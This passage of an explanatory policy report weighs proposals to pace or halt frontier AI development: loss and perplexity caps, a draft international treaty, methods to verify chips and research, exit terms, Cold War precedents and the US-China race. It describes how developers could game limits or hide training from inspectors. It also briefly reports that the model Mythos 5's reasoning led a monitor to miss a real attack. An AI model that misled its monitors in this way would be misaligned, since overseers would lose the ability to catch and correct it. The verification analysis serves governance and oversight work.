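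Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes these drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The main drawback of limiting loss is that it measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and doesn't reflect what the model gains later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

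OpenAI's models make the gap look even larger. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, although it came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss could have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Such a limit would matter more today because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

Kaplan's second concern is cheating. Using almost no extra resources, a developer could change its training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. Embedded evaluators might catch a trick this crude, but a subtle change in training could pass for an ordinary engineering choice.

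The third drawback is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A badly chosen speed limit could make each new model less trustworthy as well as less capable than it would have been.

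Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress, using data from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. With perplexity held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the open-weight frontier. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

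If the same were true of closed models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. With a slowdown of that size, time horizons on METR's measure would double about every seven months and still grow more than threefold in a year. Ivanov doubts that the result would hold under a cap, because companies would put all their effort into the methods it did not cover. A cap on perplexity would be a fairly mild form of pacing.

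Developers would also need a common test to apply a shared limit. Different models divide text into tokens differently, and OpenAI's rivals cannot run their models on its private code. The choice of text may not matter much, because Ivanov found that scores on web text, code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly after an adjustment for tokens. But the developers would still need test material that none of them had trained on.

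Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability without naming a concrete alternative. Kaplan's reply partly addresses this by proposing to track loss together with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Four measures would be harder for a company to cheat on than one, but negotiators would have more to argue about, since two companies could each be ahead on a different measure.

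### A full halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed worldwide halt would last until work could safely resume, perhaps for decades. The public statement of October 2025 covered only superintelligence, and called for a prohibition lasting at least until there was broad scientific consensus on safety, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. Neither proposal is meant to be permanent, but both place the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Altman and Brockman's plan would also place a burden of proof on developers at each threshold, but they could keep building in the meantime.

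Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. This position differs from Anthropic's five months earlier, when the company wanted an option to pause. The two are compatible if the option is only for emergencies, but a negotiator would ask for different things depending on which position they followed.

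That third reason is the main point of disagreement with the institute. Pacing could provide enough time if alignment needs a year or two of hard work on models like today's, and a halt of decades would then waste a great deal. But if alignment needs decades, an extra year or two only postpones the disaster. The incidents of 2026 don't settle how long alignment will take. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, which suggests ordinary engineering can make progress. However, the companies measured that progress in models whose capabilities were still limited, and a method that works on them might fail on a system much better than people at finding the method's weaknesses.

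The two sides also disagree about the tools alignment researchers need. Altman and Pachocki believe people will not make enough progress on alignment without AI systems working alongside them, and OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher partly for that purpose. A halt would leave researchers with existing models, which can already do useful safety research, but it would prevent the development of better ones, which are also the systems that could start recursive self-improvement.

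### Delayed benefits, stockpiled chips and market power

The most direct drawback of a pause is that people would wait longer for any good AI would do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. The delay is a personal matter for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The longer a pause lasts, the more it must reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile. Suppose that AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years, and that a one-year pause loses one of those years. The pause loses 2% of the total benefit, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than two percentage points. A 20-year pause would have to lower it by more than 40 points. Someone who counts benefits over centuries will accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk, and so will someone who thinks a catastrophe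 would be worse than losing the benefits. But the calculation depends on years being interchangeable, and people who would die during the pause cannot make up the loss later.

Supporters can reply that people could keep using existing models during a pause in building new ones, and that most of the economy has barely begun to use them. Pacing would sacrifice less than a full stop, and Amodei expects progress under it to "still seem fast".

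A second objection is that a pause could end with a sudden jump in capabilities. Chip factories would keep working while training stopped. If the available compute doubled each year, the first training run after a two-year pause could use four times as much as the last one before it. Without the pause, developers would have built intermediate systems and learned from their faults. During the pause, researchers would also accumulate two years of ideas, which are even harder for a government to restrict than chips.

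A sudden jump in AI capability when the limit is lifted is a serious problem for a pause that expires on a fixed date. It is a much smaller problem if the limit rises in steps, as in Altman and Brockman's plan, because developers would have to build and study the intermediate models. The jump would also probably not take AI beyond the level it would have reached by then without a pause. Companies that cannot train larger models may also buy fewer chips, or use them to serve customers, which would make the jump smaller. The problem is worst for a cap on perplexity, because reinforcement learning would keep improving under the cap, and a better pretrained model would gain from all of those improvements at once when the cap was lifted.

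A third worry is entrenchment, because the leading companies would help write the rules. OpenAI says competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and an agreement to slow down would reduce competition in one respect. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but smaller competitors may worry that this would preserve the leaders' advantage.

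Whether a pause entrenches the leading companies depends on its design. A cap on capability could shrink their advantage, because it affects the most advanced company first and followers can catch up until they reach the cap themselves. Audits, embedded evaluators and licenses are more likely to protect large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. Lawmakers could exempt developers well below the frontier, but the rules could still begin to apply to a small company just as it became a real competitor. A strict ban on new frontier models might entrench the leaders most, because customers would have to keep buying from the few companies that already had one.

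### Are the companies sincere?

Anthropic published its June essay while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for the sale only days earlier. The essay's warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself also promotes Anthropic's product, and an analyst told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the essay was more about strategic marketing than any concrete effort to restrain developers.

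Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the employee letter, rejects the claim that its signers have ulterior motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that every signer he knows is sincere, and suspects that people talk of ulterior motives partly because they fear the danger is real. His testimony is reasonable evidence about some employees, but much weaker evidence about a company's board or investors. Sincerity is also a separate question from whether a pause is wise, since a company could want one for selfish reasons and still be right about the risk.

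A company's concessions are more informative than its statements. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. These concessions are real but small for companies of this size, and either company could reverse its decision at any time. Both are also still automating their own research. In the plan that called for an international body able to slow AI development, OpenAI also said it expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

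## What would a treaty contain, and could cheating be detected?

A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it likes, so rival states would need a treaty before they could rely on each other's restraint. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, has published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with 15 articles and the reasoning behind each. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and they call their numerical limits guesses. But the draft is specific enough to show what a treaty would have to control and where cheating would be easiest.

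### The limits on training and chips

The draft has separate rules for three kinds of training:

- New models: states ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Existing models: states ban further training of more than 10^23 FLOP on any model that predates the treaty.
- Medium-sized runs: anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP has to report the run in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

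Smaller runs need no permission. A new technical body could also exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Developers had already trained models above the top limit when Scher and colleagues chose it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were over the limit. People could keep using these models, but the limit on further training would stop developers from improving them much, so AI would stay roughly as capable as it was when the treaty was signed.

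States would also have to register and monitor every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips widely used to train AI. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone could try to evade the rule by linking several small clusters, so the draft counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are.

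### Why the treaty restricts research

A compute cap weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap would achieve as much after five years as a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP does today (3^5 = 243). States could lower the cap to compensate, but it would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can reach that in a week. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters that a small business can afford, and eventually for ordinary computers.

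Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress.

The draft therefore restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they accept it here because they see no other way to keep the cap effective.

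The research ban would be harder to police than the cap. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the treaty's registration threshold for a cluster, so much of the forbidden research could happen on untracked chips. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would still need a big cluster to find out which of its ideas were useful.

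Scher expects criminal penalties and stigma to cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its former level, and calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed to 10% of its present rate, the cap would take about 42 years to weaken as much as it otherwise would in four. But prison sentences do not deter AI agents, which already do part of the leading companies' research.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues focused their draft on restricting training because they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much. They warned that if this changed, a treaty would also have to control what people use models for, which requires more invasive checks. Their judgment is now out of date, so a treaty signed today would probably need those checks.

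### Who would enforce it?

The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council and could later admit other countries to it. The technical body would write the detailed rules, and either country could veto them. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

A state that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site. If the council agreed, the accused state would have 24 hours to open the site. A state found to be cheating could face closer monitoring, the loss of its AI chips, and sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The other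 members would promise not to retaliate if the action was proportionate and aimed only to stop the AI project.

These steps would work better against small countries than against the two largest powers. The council acts by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. But protective actions need no prior vote, and the council reviews them only afterward. If one superpower cheated, the other could impose its own sanctions, and after that it would have to resort to the sabotage that deterrence proposals rely on.

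The procedure may also be too slow. It allows five days for an explanation and one for access, so it could take six days even if the council decided instantly. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, or 50 times the limit for a training run. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy existing AI chips, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to build new infrastructure. They concluded that the extra warning time was not clearly worth the loss of useful AI.

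### Building the off switch first

The institute's "off switch" would let states prepare for a halt without agreeing to one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a switch with several levels, because an emergency might require shutting down only one project, while a wider danger might call for a pause of months or a moratorium of decades.

The main argument for building a verification system early is that chip registers, trained inspectors and secure monitoring hardware take years to produce. A government that waited until it was convinced of the danger would have no way to check whether its rivals were complying with a treaty. People who doubt that AI will escape control might still want the same tools for use against terrorists.

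The treaty draft includes a hypothetical sequence that starts this way:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
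3. They negotiate the limits and test the methods of verification.
4. The full treaty takes effect.

In the next two stages, the world solves the safety problems and then builds superintelligence. The sequence has no dates. The early stages would be much easier to agree on than the treaty, because they do not require anyone to stop. But companies would keep making and selling chips in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues expect tracking to get harder the longer it is delayed.

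Scher and colleagues also mention more literal off switches. Each superpower could install a kill switch in the other's data centers, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licenses. The draft leaves these devices out. They would make the treaty much harder to abandon, but they would also give a rival country power over any business or hospital that had come to depend on AI.

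### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to know where AI chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the treaty's top limit, and when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered them.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
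| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For all but the largest clusters, authorities would arrive just before a cheater could finish a banned training run. The treaty text sets a stricter deadline of 120 days for states to register every cluster above the limit, which looks unrealistic if the smallest ones take two years to find.

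*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data center. This needs no new technology, but it reveals who is buying chips and how many, which companies and armed forces may want to keep secret.

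Tracking is much less reliable for chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure stayed hidden in one place, those 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in 12 days. China also has a growing chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

Future chips could report their location. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was without revealing what it was computing. Someone might cheat by extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and using it to send replies from somewhere else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure version would take two to four years to develop. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms of this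 kind, and still considered two to five years the most relevant estimate.

Physical inspections of data centers could begin right away. Inspectors would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras so that nobody could move chips unnoticed between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 cameras watching nuclear sites. Inspections work well at declared sites, but inspectors cannot find an undeclared site unless someone tells them where to look.

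Inspections also let foreigners into buildings that may hold military or commercial secrets. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, but a state could exploit this by hiding a forbidden project in a military data center. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of another member, a right much like the one in the draft, but Scher notes that none has ever used it.

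### Checking what the chips are computing

A registered data center could legally run existing models, so inspectors need to distinguish that work from training. In the most thorough method that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator logs everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust. If the results match and the log accounts for nearly all the chips' time, too little time remains for a secret training run. But the rerun requires the operator's code and model weights, which may be among a government's most valuable secrets. Nobody has yet built a data center that the US and Chinese governments would both trust with them.

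Measuring a data center's power use and network traffic exposes much less confidential information, but is easier to fool. A developer might disguise training by running it 20% slower, for example, a delay that a determined state could easily accept. Inspectors could make this harder by reviewing the code once, recording the power use of an approved task, and watching for departures from that pattern.

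Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions send and receive little. Operators could divide their chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Existing technology is nearly sufficient, and inspectors would need to see only the equipment, not the code. This method would hamper models that handle images or video, and it would fail if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections.

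Groups of 128 are also too large for the draft treaty, because 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about three months. The groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need another method as well.

A more flexible approach is to put a second processor beside each AI chip, in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The second processor could block forbidden work, or report only whether the owner was complying. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, and that mass-producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take about another year. Each country would have to be sure the other had not built a secret way around it.

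Enforcing the research ban would require closer inspection of code. Scher favors using AI to review the code at companies such as OpenAI and to check every large training run for new methods. If a secret team invented a better algorithm on hidden chips, it would then risk discovery by using the algorithm on a large registered cluster. The reviewing AI could report violations without showing the code to human inspectors.

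Commercial tools already review code for bugs, but inspectors would also have to confirm that a company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the review tool. Anthropic saw a similar failure with Mythos 5, when the model's own reasoning led one monitor to overlook a real attack.

Inspectors could also use AI to scan what people ask models to do. This would help detect research by AI agents, but it would expose users' private conversations to automated screening. It would also miss any model running on hidden chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

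### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying a research ban. Intelligence agencies can look for them without a rival's cooperation. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat of such a site. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

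A state might hide a data center inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so the draft's plan includes visits to aluminum smelters. Agencies can do most of this work today, but they have difficulty sharing what they find, because a report to the treaty's technical body could reveal how they got the information.

Interviews can uncover activity that satellites miss. The top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier research, few enough for inspectors to keep track of many of them. Inspectors could question these researchers and notice when experts leave their jobs without explanation. Interviews could start immediately, though companies might worry that their staff would reveal trade secrets. Researchers can also lie, and polygraphs are not reliable enough to show whether they have. The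 draft would let a researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but few people would reveal a secret government project in front of that government.

Whistleblowers can report a secret project without waiting for an inspector to ask. Scher suggests copying a US program that pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. That program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. States could set this up quickly, but a whistleblower might reveal military secrets unrelated to the treaty, and a government might see the rewards as bribes for treason.

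A secret project can protect itself from whistleblowers by employing few people. This will become easier as AI improves, because a project that uses AI agents to do its research needs chips but hardly any staff. Interviews with staff would become less useful for the same reason.

Together, these methods would probably make it hard to hide a training run on tens of thousands of chips, but research on a few dozen would be much easier to hide. That may be enough if the race is a trust dilemma, but a state determined to win could still make progress in secret. The institute has an interest in showing that a halt is practical, but its researchers acknowledge the difficulties. Scher remains uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify, and Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they studied still need years of development.

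### How would an agreement end?

A treaty also needs terms for leaving it and for lifting its limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed the exit terms of several arms-control and environmental agreements:

- Nuclear weapons: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.
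- Other weapons: the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.
- The environment: the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol.

None of these agreements lists achievements that would bring it to an end. Most of their exit terms cover a country that wants to leave early, with notice periods from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. Several allow a country to leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on these grounds in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members still do not recognize the withdrawal.

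Finke recommends that an agreement capping training compute require four months' notice before members resume training above the cap. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, once far behind, has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data center for them. Members would want to be free to resume before the data center is finished. Finke assumes that the cap is roughly what one American data center contributes to a frontier training run, and the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months.

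That reasoning does not fit the institute's much lower limit. A thousand H100s can perform 10^24 operations in 12 days, and an outsider could probably install them in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that construction might be faster at a smaller scale, and that members might need less protection if they could monitor chips worldwide.

The institute's draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This longer period protects the remaining members from a country that leaves in order to race, while Finke's shorter one protects a country that leaves because an outsider is catching up. Neither superpower seems likely to give up its chips before leaving.

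Finke also compares conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it could arrive without AI having become safer, and developers could spend the final months preparing to advance quickly once the cap rises. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that raising the cap is safe, because weaker models might be safe when stronger ones are not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose. Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough.

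Finke therefore proposes an agreement that lasts five years, while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The Vienna Convention of 1985 used a similar approach. Its members committed mainly to research, and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, the limits would come first because the technology is developing much faster.

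The default if talks fail could matter more than the conditions themselves. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted to resume could refuse to extend the agreement. The institute's draft has no end date and could be weakened only if the United States and China both agreed, so either country could keep the limits in place. Finke's plan also assumes a cap on compute without a ban on research, so better algorithms could undo much of the cap's effect within the five years.

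### Two precedents from the Cold War

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. France, which had not joined them, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. The United States followed two weeks later.

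The moratorium shows that hostile powers can stop a dangerous activity together for years without a formal agreement. But each side could detect the other's large explosions from far away, and AI training gives off no comparable signal. The Soviet Union carried out dozens of tests in the autumn the moratorium ended, which it must have been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. An AI developer could also prepare for a restart during a pause. That might be more dangerous, because new bomb tests improved arsenals that both sides already had, while a head start in recursive self-improvement might be decisive.

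In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they were difficult to detect. A similar compromise on AI would ban large training runs and allow small-scale research. This would be easier to verify than a ban that covered both, but it would gradually weaken as better algorithms let smaller training runs produce equally capable models.

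The Biological Weapons Convention is a more discouraging precedent. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. No country has ever formally withdrawn from the convention, but membership is poor evidence of compliance.

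The Soviet violation shows that a ban without inspections may not restrain a determined state, and that an insider can expose what other methods miss, though perhaps only after many years. It does not show that an AI treaty with inspections would fail. A large training run is easier to find than a weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. But secret AI research on a few chips is more like the Soviet program, so a ban on research could fail in the same way.

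Both precedents may make restraint look easier than it would be with AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that countries often gave up little in the short term when they accepted earlier bans. AI, by contrast, will probably bring large economic and military gains before the point at which its development has to stop. A government that kept to an AI treaty would therefore give up much more than one that gave up anthrax.

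## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The most common American objection to slowing AI development is that China would take the lead. AI companies had used this argument for years to oppose regulation, and it came up again in September 2026 after Amodei published the pacing plan. Asked that week whether he would support a slowdown, President Trump cited China and said, "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

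### What the objection claims

The objection contains four claims:

- China would not stop. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a new US-China dialogue that covers model testing and serious incidents. It includes no commitment to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.
- A lost lead might be impossible to recover. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, points out that the United States could answer a Soviet lead in missiles by building missiles faster. But better AI helps to build better AI. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who fears that a country that fell behind could never catch up.
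- Second place would mean subordination. Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and thinks it could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.
- A less careful state would build the dangerous system anyway. In a passage quoted by Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei warns that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent.

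The fourth claim is the most awkward for supporters of a pause, because it is based on their main fear. If it is right, an American pause would only change which country caused a loss of control, and perhaps make one more likely.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) adds a commercial version of the argument. A country could win by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections and recalls only work if a company controls the model, and no company can once anyone can download it. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, one Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months.

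### How far ahead is the United States?

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, puts the lead at six to nine months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts it at four to eight.

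Closed models' lead over open-weight models seems to have shrunk since 2025. NDTV reports that AISI estimates China's best open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

These figures compare models that companies have released or let others test. OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models internally, so the American lead is longer than these figures show if Chinese companies hold back less, but shorter if China has secret projects.

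The American lead in computing power is much larger. Of all the AI compute installed since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7 to 1, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses 9 to 1. *The Epoch Brief* also reports that new capacity is doubling every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would reach today's American level in a little over two years.

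Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China, with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity but is short of good chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei's chips will provide about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia's, and think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030.

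The large American advantage in chips has produced a surprisingly small lead of only a few months. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security predicted that the gap in capabilities would widen as export controls took effect, if technical trends continued (CNAS 2025). AISI's figures suggest that it narrowed instead. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers have been able to copy American work and use American chips.

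### How much time does the lead buy?

If the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of the follower's pace, the gap shrinks by 1 − r months each month, so the follower catches up after L/(1 − r) months. A leader 7 months ahead could stop completely for 7 months, or run at half the follower's pace for 14 months, before losing its lead.

Both choices delay the leader's own progress by the same amount, but the gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period. After 14 months at half speed, the leader has made 7 months of progress and is 7 months behind where it would have been.

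The leader would not lose just because the follower caught up, since it could then resume full speed and stay even. A government that wanted to keep a three-month margin could give up only four months of its lead, minus the time it needed to notice that the follower was close and restart its own projects.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, but would have democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows. A seven-month lead is too short for that, so his plan needs a longer lead, a slowdown in China as well, or an agreement with China.

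### What if the follower is copying?

The argument that slowing down would hand China the lead overlooks that a slowdown by American companies could slow China too. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent himself told Congress in September that Chinese firms distill American closed models. If American companies stopped producing better models, Chinese companies would have nothing better to distill.

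AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though the lead is only four to eight months, because much of China's progress comes from distillation and American algorithms. With a seven-month lead, this implies that China on its own would progress at about 58% of its present pace (7 ÷ 12).

Parrack's estimates allow a rough check on that figure. By those estimates, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. A Chinese company working alone would move at about 53% of the American pace (1 ÷ 1.9). Yet Chinese companies have roughly kept up, so copying may have supplied the rest. Both estimates are rough, and their agreement could be a coincidence.

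If 58% of China's progress is its own and the rest depends on how fast the leader moves, the lead lasts longer at every speed:

| American pace | 7-month lead, no copying | 9-month lead, no copying | 7-month lead, with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 36 months | 48 months |
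| Total delay gained | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |

The estimates in the last column are probably too optimistic for the early months of a pause. A follower seven months behind could still learn from the work the leader did before stopping, and would slow down mainly as it got close. Once it caught up, it would have nobody left to copy, but the lead would already be gone.

A blog post titled *America First* goes further and explicitly speculates that American companies could coordinate to slow the advance of their public capabilities while slowing their internal progress much less. Foreign developers would then have less to copy, and the American lead would survive. But that would defeat much of the purpose of a pause, because an internal model that automates AI research is the system most likely to start recursive self-improvement.

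If China stole an American model's weights, the United States would at once lose the lead that model gave it, however many months that was. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" for this reason, and notes that American companies are not on course to secure their models against a hostile state. AI Futures Project points out that racing to superhuman AI with security this weak could give it to China immediately afterward. Slowing capabilities development while rushing to improve security might even leave the United States with a larger lead.

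That is a good argument for better security but a weaker one for a pause. Companies could tighten their security without slowing down, and a pause would not guarantee that they tightened it.

### Can export controls lengthen the lead?

Export controls limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, a former national security official, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to these was the most significant factor the United States could control in the AI gap between the two countries. Chhabra presented the controls as protecting national security, but they also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In a 2026 paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that the main task for democracies was to avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

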